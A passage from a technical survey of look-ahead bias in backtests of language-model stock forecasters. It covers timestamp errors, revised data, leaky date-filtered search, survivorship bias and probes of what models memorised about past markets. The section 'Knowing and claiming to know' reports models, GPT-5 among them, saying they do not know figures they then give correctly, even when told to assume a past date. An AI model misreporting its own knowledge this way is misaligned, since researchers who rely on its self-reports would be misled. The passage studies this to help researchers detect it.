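Any of these explanations could be true, and several may be true at once. The 2021 figure is the least reliable because it covers the fewest days and has the greatest risk of contamination. The results for 2022 and 2023 are harder to dismiss, since the training data would have to extend well past the stated cutoff for a leak to explain them. Little of the strategy's performance remained by 2024. A cost of 10 bp per round trip lowered the Sharpe ratio by about 1.7 over the whole test, and a similar reduction would have made the 2024 figure negative.

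### Training a predictor on the text instead

In *Expected Returns and Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2022, Bryan Kelly, Dacheng Xiu and Yifei Chen use a language model to turn each article into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, rather than asking the model whether the news is good. They then train a separate predictor on past returns. The study covers 16 stock markets and news in 13 languages, according to *Discussion*, Li's 2024 conference slides about the paper.

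He repeated the method with US headlines. For each headline $i$, the language model produces an embedding $e_i$. A ridge regression then looks for weights $b$ that link embeddings to the next day's returns $r_i$:

$$\hat{b} = \arg\min_b \sum_i (r_i - b^\top e_i)^2 + \kappa \lVert b \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and a higher $\kappa$ makes the penalty stronger. Without the penalty, a regression with thousands of inputs would fit a lot of noise. To forecast returns in 2020, He fitted the weights on 2012 to 2017, chose $\kappa$ using 2018 and 2019, and then left everything fixed for the year.

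This predictor learns what prices did after similar news, including when they reversed. In He's data, headlines reporting higher earnings came with an initial rise of 93 bp, followed by a fall of 20 bp over the next ten days. A model asked whether such news is good would label it good, and buying on that label after the initial rise would lose money, whereas the regression can learn to predict the fall.

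Lopez-Lira and Tang compared GPT-4 with a predictor using OpenAI's embeddings and found that GPT-4 did better. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.97 against 2.53 for overnight news, and 2.63 against 1.71 for intraday news. But they trained the predictor on only six months of data at a time and stopped the fitting after ten steps. They say both methods could do better with more tuning.

He's results raise the more basic question of whether either approach needs a language model. The table gives Sharpe ratios for 2004 to 2025, with every stock weighted equally.

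| Forecast | Before costs | After costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings from RoBERTa | 4.92 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings from Llama 2 | 4.97 | 1.24 |
| Average past return for the type of news | 6.35 | 2.50 |
| Same, with broad topics and a short word list | 6.36 | 2.27 |

The third forecast sorts headlines into 873 categories, such as analyst downgrades, and uses the average return that followed each category in earlier years. The fourth uses only 38 broad topics and ten pairs of words like "raise" and "cut". Both beat the embeddings. Adding Llama 2's embeddings to the category averages raised the Sharpe ratio before costs from 6.35 to 6.83, so the embeddings add a little information that the averages lack. With companies weighted by market value, all four forecasts lost money after costs.

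These Sharpe ratios are not comparable with GPT-4's 2.97, because the period, stocks and holding time all differ. But they do suggest comparing GPT-4 with the average past return for each type of news. Lopez-Lira and Tang showed that GPT-4 beats a commercial sentiment score, but they did not make this comparison. Since most of GPT-4's drift came from insider trades and dividends, a simple table of those averages might have done as well.

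Most of He's test period falls before the end of Llama 2's training. From 2023 to 2025, after the training cutoff, the embedding portfolio still had a Sharpe ratio of 4.15 before costs. News therefore still helped predict short-term stock movements when the model could not have memorised the outcomes.

### Newer models

All of these language models are now old, and a current one, whose training data cover all of 2021 to 2024, must be tested on newer headlines. Old models also become unavailable. Lopez-Lira and Tang wanted models with early cutoffs, but researchers could no longer access the first suitable versions of Claude and Gemini.

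In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the test on S&P 500 companies, using news from January to July 2026. They wrote down their hypotheses and trading rules in advance and kept the 2026 results locked until the analysis was final. They mainly tested decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Each model received the news at 9:15, with company names removed, and estimated how the stock would perform over the next five days.

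To score the models, Dehkordi and colleagues ranked each day's stocks by the model's estimate and by the actual price move, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For three commercial models, the average correlation was between 0.074 and 0.077 for the move from the previous close to the open, and between −0.001 and 0.002 for the move from the open to the close. Some of the overnight move had already happened by 9:15, because trading before the official open starts at 4:00. Someone buying at the open had no measurable advantage left, and no strategy the researchers had registered in advance made a convincing profit after costs.

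The commercial models came out in October 2026, so their training data may include news from the test period. That would normally make a positive result suspect, but it makes the models' failure after the open more convincing, since any memorised outcomes should have helped them.

Dehkordi and colleagues also trained their own model on news and returns from 2024 and 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, which they had kept out of training, the correlation between its predictions and the full day's move was 0.065. In the 2026 test the correlation fell to 0.020, no longer clearly different from zero. For an ordinary generative model with an April 2024 cutoff, it dropped from 0.052 to 0.001 on a smaller sample.

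This result is consistent with the GPT-4 experiment, which also found no drift in large companies, the only kind in the S&P 500. Dehkordi and colleagues did not test the small stocks that produced most of GPT-4's profit, so their results cannot show whether a current model would still find drift there.

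## Keeping later information out of the inputs

Testing a model only on headlines published after its training keeps later information out of its weights, but that information can still enter through the prompt. Most of the errors that let it in are mundane, such as a wrong timestamp, a revised figure or a web page that someone later edited.

Later information often gets into a backtest's inputs because someone has confused two dates. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, separates a data item's reference time, the moment it describes, from its availability, when someone could first read it. A company's profit for the quarter to 31 March has a reference time of 31 March, but the company may not publish it until late April. A backtest that files it under 31 March would then give the model the figure about four weeks before it was published.

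Fonseca turns the requirement into a definition. Let $I$ and $I'$ be two versions of history that agree on everything available by time $t$ and may differ in any way afterwards, written $I \approx_t I'$. A backtest is free of look-ahead if its decision $d_t$ is always the same in both:

$$I \approx_t I' \;\Rightarrow\; d_t(I) = d_t(I')$$

If a change to later data ever changes the decision at $t$, some of that data must have reached it.

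### Headlines joined to prices by date

Wang's rta-bench-1, a backtest for language models that trade large US stocks, includes an example of how much the timing of news can matter. The example is a simple rule that needs no language model. It buys a stock for one day after a headline says the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut. Wang ran the rule on headlines from 2026 in two ways:

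| Average return per trade | Joined by calendar date, traded close to close | Replayed by publication time, traded from the next open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trades | 32.0 bp (444 trades) | −6.7 bp (458 trades) |
| The 178 headlines published after the close | 103.0 bp | −8.3 bp |

The Harrow headline shows where the 103 bp come from. It appeared at 18:10 on Tuesday, so a join by calendar date pairs it with Tuesday's close of $50.00. The backtest buys at that price, sells at Wednesday's close of $52.26 and records a gain of 4.5%. Buying at Wednesday's open would have gained 0.5%.

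These 178 headlines account for more than the whole profit. If each is one trade, the other 266 trades in the first column lost an average of about 15 bp.

Matching news to returns by calendar date instead of publication time distorts results most for earnings and outlook news, because companies often release it in the evening. In Wang's data, 39% of earnings headlines came out after the close, compared with 1% of headlines about analysts' ratings. After bad earnings news, stocks trailed the market the next day by an average of 0.79% by calendar date, but only 0.08% by publication time. The choice also affects tests of a language model's scores. When GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated the tone of the headlines, the rank correlation between its ratings and the next day's returns was 0.050 by calendar date and 0.021 by publication time.

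The damage seems to come mainly from the price at which the backtest trades. Wang also gave trading agents the evening's headlines before they decided, but still filled their orders at the next open. Their returns did not improve (average change −1.4 percentage points, 95% interval −4.4 to +1.9), although these agents also gained nothing measurable from correctly timed news.

Some timing errors distort a backtest far more than others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, changed one rule at a time in backtests that used only prices and trading volumes. A strategy using ridge regression to forecast large US stocks five days ahead had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.68 after costs when it used data up to the close and bought at the next open. Buying at the same day's open, hours before most of that data existed, raised the ratio by 21.65, while buying at the same day's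 close lowered it by only 0.03. Buying at the same day's close can distort results much more when the inputs include news, because a headline published that evening can move the price by several percent before the next open.

A researcher can look for this error by splitting the trades by publication time. If nearly all the profit comes from headlines published after the close, the trading price probably predates the news. To prevent it, Wang's code shows a headline only if it came out strictly before the close, which is at 13:00 on some days, and fills orders at the next open. It treats an item with a date but no time as published at the end of that day. It reads a time without a zone as New York time, so an item really stamped in UTC appears a few hours late. (A stamp in California time would appear three hours early, so it is worth asking the vendor which zone a feed uses.)

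### Revised figures

Some data change after publication. Statistical offices revise their first estimates of economic growth and employment, and companies occasionally restate their accounts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data repositories no longer carry the original figures.

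Suppose Harrow reports earnings of $1.20 a share for 2018 and corrects them to $0.80 in March 2020. In a backtest for June 2019, the model should be given $1.20. If the database holds only the corrected figure, the model gets a lower number than investors had at the time, and may avoid the stock before the correction lowers its price. The prompt would not look wrong, because $0.80 is the correct figure for 2018.

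The remedy is a point-in-time database, which stores every version of a figure with its publication date. The backtest then uses the latest version published before the decision. A researcher can check whether a database works this way by looking up a few well-known restatements and comparing the stored values with the original press releases.

### Searching the web as of a past date

Some systems let the model search the web. In a backtest, the researcher usually limits the search to pages from before the decision date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such limits in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. They set the date limit to the day each question opened and had a language model grade the pages that came back. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page containing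 major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%.

Their examples show how a page gets past the filter:

- A database of missile launches went online in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023.
- The text of a 2016 article was unchanged, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
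- A page gave 2020 as its last update and also said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared such searches with the results the same search services had returned at the time. In September 2026 they began recording search results for open questions on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. After the outcomes were known, they reran the same searches for 60 questions with a date filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the results. The table gives the forecasts' Brier scores, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

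| Search results | Questions whose results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, rerun with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, rerun with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results), rerun with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% for the live results comes mostly from facts already public and from grading mistakes. Exa's filter did not help here, since the figure was 90% without it. The filter removed every page with a later date but let through pages with no date, which made up 61% of the results. Dropping all undated pages would exclude too much, because only 36.8% of the documents Tao and colleagues recorded had a date. Many of the leaking pages were sports results, but earnings releases were also common, and a stock test must keep those out.

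Searching a stored copy of the web keeps out later information much better than filtering pages by publication date. In *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) let models search a snapshot that returns each page's text as it stood on or before a chosen date. They audited 300 search sessions for research papers and 300 for code libraries, and found content that was too recent or impossible to date in three of the first group and one of the second. They also had a model forecast 150 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model did about as well as the market price when it used the snapshot. With only a publication-date filter, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score because it had access to later content.

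Even with a perfect copy of the old pages, a search engine's ranking can reveal later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", limited to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. In a stock test, a search for Harrow's risks in 2019 might put an obscure analyst's warning at the top because it later proved right. No content filter will catch this, because every page is genuine and correctly dated. Cole and colleagues found that their snapshot slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent later, about as much as live search does.

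Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple keyword method or an older model, though these may find worse pages. Recording search results live, as Tao and colleagues did, preserves the original ranking, but only for searches that someone ran at the time. A headline test can avoid the search engine by using an archived news feed with reliable publication times.

### Notes that an agent wrote later

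A trading agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to buy and sell. Many agents also store notes on past trades and put the relevant ones into later prompts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that a note written after a trade can reveal the trade's outcome in a prompt for a decision dated before that outcome was known.

Suppose an agent sells Harrow on 10 March and writes on 20 March: "I sold too early. The shares recovered within a week." If the program files this note under the date of the trade, a rerun of the backtest could retrieve it on 12 March, before the shares have recovered. The program should therefore date each note by when the agent wrote it and retrieve only notes written before the current decision. Every new run should start with an empty memory. Prompts can also carry later information. If a researcher improves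 a prompt after seeing the results for June, a test of the new prompt on May is no longer independent of later results.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 published studies. Their timing criterion applied to 14, all of which documented the timing of their information and trades only partly. These gaps in reporting don't show how many of the results were wrong.

### Stock lists drawn from today's survivors

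The choice of stocks can also bring later information into a backtest. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's large US companies. Buying equal amounts of all 56 and holding them through 2020 takes no stock-picking skill, yet it would have returned 40.1%, against 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The list favours companies that did well, because a company that did badly after 2020 was less likely to be large enough to be included in 2026.

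Some of the gap may have other causes, since SPY gives larger companies more weight and the two portfolios have different mixes of industries. But the pattern over time fits survivorship. In 2022, the 56 stocks lost 12.4% and SPY lost 18.6%. In 2026, when the list was current, the stocks gained 11.4% and SPY gained 12.1%.

Later information can also enter less obviously, through the choice of assets. Xu and colleagues found that FinCon, a system of several cooperating language models, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles over its training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule on the first day of the test. The CryptoTrade paper justified its choice of cryptocurrencies to trade with market values from June 2024, although its main tests took place in 2023.

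Survivorship bias does not always inflate a backtest's returns. Lopez-Lira and Tang's main strategy earned most of its profit from short sales, so leaving out companies that later collapsed would probably have removed some of its most profitable trades.

The full remedy is to rebuild the list as it stood on each date, including companies that later went bankrupt or were taken over, and to record what their shareholders finally received. Without that data, the researcher can compare the strategy with an equal-weight portfolio of the same stocks. Beating SPY in 2020 with Wang's list would prove very little, because the choice of stocks could account for it, but that choice would be less likely to explain beating the equal-weight portfolio's 40.1% return.

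### Randomising the future

Fonseca's definition suggests a direct test, which is to change the later data and see whether anything earlier changes. Wang's benchmark does this with recorded runs. It picks a cut day and makes three copies of the market in which random values replace every price and headline after that day. On each copy, it replays the model's recorded answers so that the portfolio develops as before, and it rebuilds the prompts. Each prompt up to the cut must match the original byte for byte. Any difference means that information from after the cut got into the prompt. The test takes little compute because it never calls the model.

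To find out whether the check works, Wang planted four kinds of leak in four recorded runs from each of three periods, 48 cases in all:

| Planted leak | Caught with cuts at fixed points | Caught with cuts on decision days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines joined by calendar date | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Next day's return added to the prompt | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Headline times four hours early | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
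| One headline in twenty dated three days early | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The original version placed its cuts 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, but the agents decided only after every fifth close. Suppose an agent decides after Monday's close, and its prompt wrongly includes headlines from Monday evening. If the cut is at Wednesday's close, every copy still has the real Monday evening headlines, so Monday's prompt matches across copies and the check misses the leak. The next decision comes after the cut, so the check doesn't compare it. A cut at Monday's close would randomise the evening headlines, so the prompt would change and the check would catch the leak.

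All the leaks that the check missed were in the 2026 period, when none of the three cuts fell on a decision day. That would happen about half the time if each cut had a one-in-five chance of falling on one. The headlines dated three days early were easier to catch because they reached prompts up to three days before the cut. After Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms on the unaltered code.

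A similar detector missed 18 of the 33 leaks that Fonseca planted in small test programs. Some fell between the dates it sampled. Others revealed only a yes-or-no fact, such as whether tomorrow's price rises, and random data may happen to give the same answer as the real data. Fonseca designed these cases to defeat detectors, so the miss rate is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on ordinary backtests. Fonseca's own checker analyses when each input becomes available instead of sampling dates. It caught all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of 20 programs that had none.

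Randomising the future also relies on the dates in the database being correct. If a feed stamps a 16:05 headline as 15:55, or a table stores restated earnings under 2018, the check treats the item as old and does not randomise it. It also cannot detect a stock list chosen with hindsight, because the list is the same in every copy. These errors need the separate checks described above.

Checking the inputs cannot rule out that the model learned the outcome in training. Wang's test replays stored answers, so it would pass whether the model had derived them from the inputs or recalled them from its training data.

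## Measuring what the model remembers about past markets

The most direct way to test whether a model has memorised an outcome is a recall probe, which asks for the outcome and gives only the name of a series and a date, for example "What was the S&P 500's closing level on 15 March 2019?" The prompt contains no news or earlier prices from which to work out the answer, so consistently precise answers must come from the model's weights.

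Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a fixed version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. They asked it for the index's close on 8,488 trading days from January 1990 to September 2023, then on days between October 2023 and February 2025. GPT-4o cannot have memorised the later closes, so its error on those days measures how well it guesses. Its average error was 0.61% on the earlier days and 16.87% on the later ones.

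### Guesses that look like memory

A small error does not always come from memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated the test with the two previous closes in the prompt:

| S&P 500 daily close | Average error before cutoff | Average error after | Direction right before cutoff | Direction right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier prices given | 0.61% | 16.87% | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Two previous closes given | 0.50% | 0.64% | 80.8% | 54.4% |

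When the prompt includes the two closes, the model's error is almost as small after the cutoff as before it. The index rarely moves by more than 1% in a day, so repeating yesterday's level gives a close estimate. This persistence makes the average error nearly useless as a sign of memory. The model's accuracy on the direction of the move still differs between the two periods, because yesterday's level barely helps predict whether today's will be higher.

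Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, control for persistence more formally. Their benchmark, FinDendro, offers four candidate values for each number, spaced by roughly one typical monthly change. It excludes a fact from the model's score if picking the candidate closest to last month's value would give the right answer, which removes 47% of the numerical facts. The benchmark also asks whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its interest rate in a given month. "Unchanged" is right 78% of the time, so Qian and colleagues compute accuracy separately for each of the three outcomes and average the results. After both controls, guessing scores about 27%.

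A model's fluent guesses can also be mistaken for memory. *NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) asked models for monthly values of financial series that do not exist, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a plausible number 96.7% of the time. Including a few invented series in a memory test shows what a model's guesses look like.

### Which outcomes do models recall?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o about much more than the S&P 500. None of the prompts behind this table included earlier values. The share prices from before the cutoff start in 2014.

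| Target | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Month-end share price, largest fifth of companies, average error | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Same, direction right | 79.5% | 46.4% |
| Month-end share price, smallest fifth, average error | 15.2% | 97.8% |
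| Same, direction right | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| A day's front-page headlines, month and year right | 90.4% | 20.7% |

The economic figures after the cutoff rest on only 6 to 17 observations each, but the gaps are large. For small companies, GPT-4o could recall the approximate price level but not which way the price had moved. Its recall was more accurate for recent years. For the largest companies, its average error was 11.3% since 1990, compared with 3.2% since 2014.

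In the headline test, GPT-4o received about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, without the date. It named the exact day 47% of the time. A model may therefore be able to work out the date in a backtest even when the prompt leaves it out.

GPT-4o recalled some large companies' share prices much more accurately than others. Its average error was 0.4% for Meta and 36% for Apple, which is at least as famous. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices, of which Apple has many more, are diluted in the training data. Stock splits may be another reason. Apple has split its shares several times, and most websites restate the old prices to match the new share count. A model that learned the restated prices would give answers far below the prices quoted at the time, and GPT-4o's Apple prices were 35% too low on average. Meta had no split in the period. Researchers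 testing recall of share prices should specify whether they want the original or the split-adjusted price, or ask only for the direction of movement.

When the prompt included the two previous month-end prices, GPT-4o got the direction right for 72% to 76% of stocks after the cutoff, about as often as before it. Nobody forecasts monthly share prices that well, so something in the scoring probably explains these figures, and they are not evidence of memory or skill.

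Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found signs of memory in embeddings, which some of the news predictors described earlier use as inputs. Embeddings of unfinished sentences such as "In Q4 2020, the earliest estimate of the US GDP growth rate ..." helped to predict inflation and unemployment. This is weaker evidence than a direct answer from the model, because both series move slowly and an embedding that encoded only the date could predict them fairly well.

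### Blurred memories

*Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), found much more uneven recall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an April 2024 cutoff. They asked the model for each quarterly figure ten times and averaged the answers. For the 2010s, the typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. Sonnet reproduced booms and recessions but missed most quarter-to-quarter swings. Crane and colleagues note that Lopez-Lira and colleagues report better recall, and attribute the difference to the model or the prompt.

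Their paper also shows how a vague memory can leak later information into a forecast. When asked for the fully revised GDP growth figure, Sonnet gave roughly a weighted average, with 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first published one. When asked for the first published figure, it still put about 34% of the weight on the revised one. A point-in-time database keeps revised figures out of the prompt, but the model can still recall them from its training.

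The blurring may also extend across time. Crane and colleagues told Sonnet to ignore all data from after the quarter in question, then compared its errors with the following quarter's surprise, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. The two were related only when the analysis controlled for current and past growth. That relation suggests that the next quarter's figure had leaked into Sonnet's answers, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

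Sonnet also made mistakes about when figures were released. Crane and colleagues asked it for the latest available month of 13 economic indicators as of each day over 60 weeks from January 2014. For 20.2% of those days, most of the answers for at least one indicator cited a figure that was not yet published.

### The most exposed targets

Larger models have memorised more about past markets. Kotawala asked several 2026 models for the US stock market's return above the Treasury bill rate in individual months between 1963 and 2022.

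| Model | Correlation with the true return | Within 25 bp of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 12% |

Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models. All four models did much worse on style returns, such as the return of small companies minus that of large ones. For momentum, Opus's correlation was 0.45 and GPT-5.4's was about zero. A long-short portfolio cancels most of the market's movement, so remembering the market return helps much less there than in a strategy that decides when to hold shares.

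Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025), in *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis*, propose using a model's recall of past returns to measure look-ahead bias. They find that the bias depends on model size, data frequency and level of aggregation, and is negligible for small models and fine-grained data.

Tests are therefore most exposed to memorisation when they use a large model and monthly data on an index, an economic series or a very large company from the decade or so before the model's cutoff. Daily returns on small companies, which produced most of the profit in the GPT-4 headline test, are probably the least exposed. That is mildly reassuring for backtests on such stocks, but the evidence on small companies comes from month-end prices and a 2024 model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on large stocks suggested that newer models can remember daily moves too. *Profit Mirage* (2025)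 reports average accuracy of 85% for prices and 90% for trends on questions about 2022 and early 2023.

### Where recall stops

Recall starts to weaken before the stated cutoff. Crane and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors roughly doubled over the year before it. News reports of an event appear immediately, but the books and papers that discuss it come out months or years later, so the training data contains less about the last year before a cutoff.

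Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured where recall stops in 15 models from seven developers. The probe names a month and asks for the direction the market then took, 20 times per month. The measured cutoff is the last month in which the model offers an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. Three small Llama models kept offering outcomes indefinitely and were right about half the time, so Jia treated them as guessing and gave them no cutoff. The other 12 had measured cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of them have an official date to compare:

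| Model | Measured cutoff | Stated cutoff | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months early |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months early |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 months early |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months early |
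| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | none |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 month late |

For the Claude models, the stated training cutoff is the reliable one. Haiku 4.5's training data run to July 2025, nine months past the point where Jia's probe stopped detecting recall.

The measured cutoff dates depend on some arbitrary choices. Changing the threshold from 10% to anywhere between 5% and 20% shifted the cutoff by at most a month for nine of the 12 models, but by nine months for Kimi-K2.6. Making the model's answers less random moved one cutoff by four months.

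A more basic problem is that the probe only finds the date after which a model stops giving outcomes. If the model still has later information but tends not to give it, its cutoff would appear earlier than it is.

### Knowing and claiming to know

FinDendro was built to measure that gap. It contains 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026, covering 12 economic series, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. After the controls for persistence and lopsided outcomes, 1,340 of them count towards accuracy.

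Qian and colleagues first ask the model for the value alone. A separate prompt lists each candidate value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing. The accuracy figures below come from the first prompt, and the model's claims of knowing or guessing come from the second.

| Model | Facts right | Facts it claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
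| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

Every model is more accurate on the facts it claims to know, so the claims are somewhat informative. But GPT-5 is also right on 61% of the facts it claims not to know, more than twice the guessing rate. For example, it claimed not to know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct figure, $55.51. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge is widest for share prices. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time.

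Restricting a backtest to outcomes that the model labels as unknown would not reliably remove the ones it has memorised. For GPT-5, this filter would keep 46% of the facts from before its measured knowledge cutoff, and the model would still get 75% of those right, compared with 33% of facts from after the cutoff.

Telling the model to assume a past date does not help either. When the prompt told GPT-5 to assume it was the end of the month before the one it was asked about, the share of answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. In a backtest, nearly all of those answers would have been counted as genuine forecasts.

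Qian and colleagues also estimate where each model's knowledge ends. Let $B$ be its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and $C$ the guessing rate of 0.27. The threshold is halfway between the two:

$$T = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C)$$

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above $T$. By this rule, GPT-5's knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. GPT-4o's ends in the first quarter of 2023, about six months before its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's ends in the second quarter of 2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023 and its responses still included claims of knowledge until early 2023.

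### Why an early cutoff is not a licence to test

A measured cutoff shows only when a model's accuracy dropped on one kind of question, so the dates between it and the stated cutoff may not be safe to use as extra test data. Qian and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing after the measured cutoff, with a margin, and point out that Llama's stated cutoff excludes ten quarters in which its accuracy had already dropped.

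The halfway rule makes this worse because it sets the cutoff while the model still has some knowledge. If a model scored 83% on the 2015 to 2020 facts, its threshold would be 55%. A later quarter with 50% accuracy would be counted as past the cutoff, even though 50% is nearly twice the guessing rate.

The FinDendro rule puts the end of GPT-4o's knowledge at March 2023. But when Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked the model for the monthly change in US payrolls from October 2014 to September 2023, its average error rounded to 0.00% over all 108 months, the last six of which fall after the FinDendro date. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but a researcher who trusted that date could have tested the model on months whose payroll figures it could already reproduce almost perfectly.

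Kotawala's experiments show that a probe can miss information a model has stored. He trained a small open model on an invented monthly series, with each value appearing five times in the training text. When he asked the model for the values, its answers were unrelated to the truth on average. He then compared the probabilities the model assigned to several candidate values, and the true value ranked first in 67% of cases, against 20% by chance. In the best of four training runs, the true value ranked first for 29 of 30 months, but the model stated it for only five. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers using those services can only run the weaker test of asking for the values.

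The measured level of recall also depends on how the question is asked. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 recalled monthly market returns with a correlation of 0.98. When asked which of two months had the higher return, it was right only 52.5% of the time, so a test that used only this comparison would have found no memory. A refusal to answer also doesn't show that a model has no memory of a return. When asked about 14 months from 2025 and 2026, Opus 4.7 answered for eight and Sonnet 4.6 for three, and those answers were close to the true returns.

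A successful probe therefore proves that the model holds the information, while a failed one leaves the question open. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe every such test as a lower bound on what the weights contain. (A successful probe doesn't show that the model draws on the memory when it forecasts. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) found memory in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna even where a trading agent built on it made no use of it.)

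Because of this asymmetry, a test should start after the stated cutoff or the measured one, whichever is later. Crane and colleagues mention two ways a model can learn of events after its stated cutoff: newer text can slip into the training data by mistake, and the people who help train the model in its final stages can pass on what they know of later events.

### Choosing the start of a clean window

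1. Fix the exact model version and use the same settings in the probe and the backtest. Switch off web search, which Jia found was on by default in several 2026 services.
2. Find the latest date the developer gives for the training data, rather than the "reliable" cutoff. If there is none, use the model's release date.
3. Write questions about the outcomes the backtest will predict, such as the open-to-close direction of the same stocks. Add some that models remember well, such as index levels and unemployment, because these are more likely to reveal late training text. Cover every month up to the present, use more than one wording, and make the model choose an answer even if it says it doesn't know.
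4. Remove questions that persistence would get right. Then measure accuracy on months after the model's release, which a fixed version cannot have seen, and use that as the guessing rate. It may be a little above the theoretical one, as GPT-5's 33% was, because models can extrapolate trends.
5. Find the last month in which accuracy is clearly above the guessing rate. With 60 questions a month and a guessing rate of 27%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a single month with accuracy below about 39% could be chance. Pooling neighbouring months narrows the range.
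6. Take the later of the stated and measured dates and add a margin. Three months is a reasonable minimum, given how far the measured dates move when the threshold or the sampling changes.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stated cutoff of January 2025 is later than the measured one, so with a three-month margin the test window would start in May 2025. For GPT-5.4-mini, the measured cutoff of September 2025 is later than the stated one, so the window would start in January 2026. Every price used to calculate returns, including the entry price, has to come from after the window starts. Waiting until the model's release date is stricter and doesn't rely on the developer's stated cutoff or the probe, but it leaves fewer months to test.

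## Telling memory from skill in a forecast

A clean window may contain only a few months of data, so researchers are tempted to test on the years before the cutoff as well. In those years, a correct forecast can come from skill or memory. Suppose one model remembers no outcomes and predicts the direction of a stock correctly 55% of the time. Another model has no skill, but it remembers 10% of the outcomes and guesses the other 90%. Its accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55, so the two models get the same score.

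Mixtures of skill and memory fit too. If a model remembers a share $m$ of the outcomes and is right on a share $s$ of the rest, its accuracy in the backtest is

$$a = m + (1-m)\,s$$

| Outcomes remembered | Accuracy on all others, including future ones | Accuracy in the backtest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 55.0% | 55% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 55% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 55% |

The backtest reveals only $a$, which is not enough to work out both $m$ and $s$.

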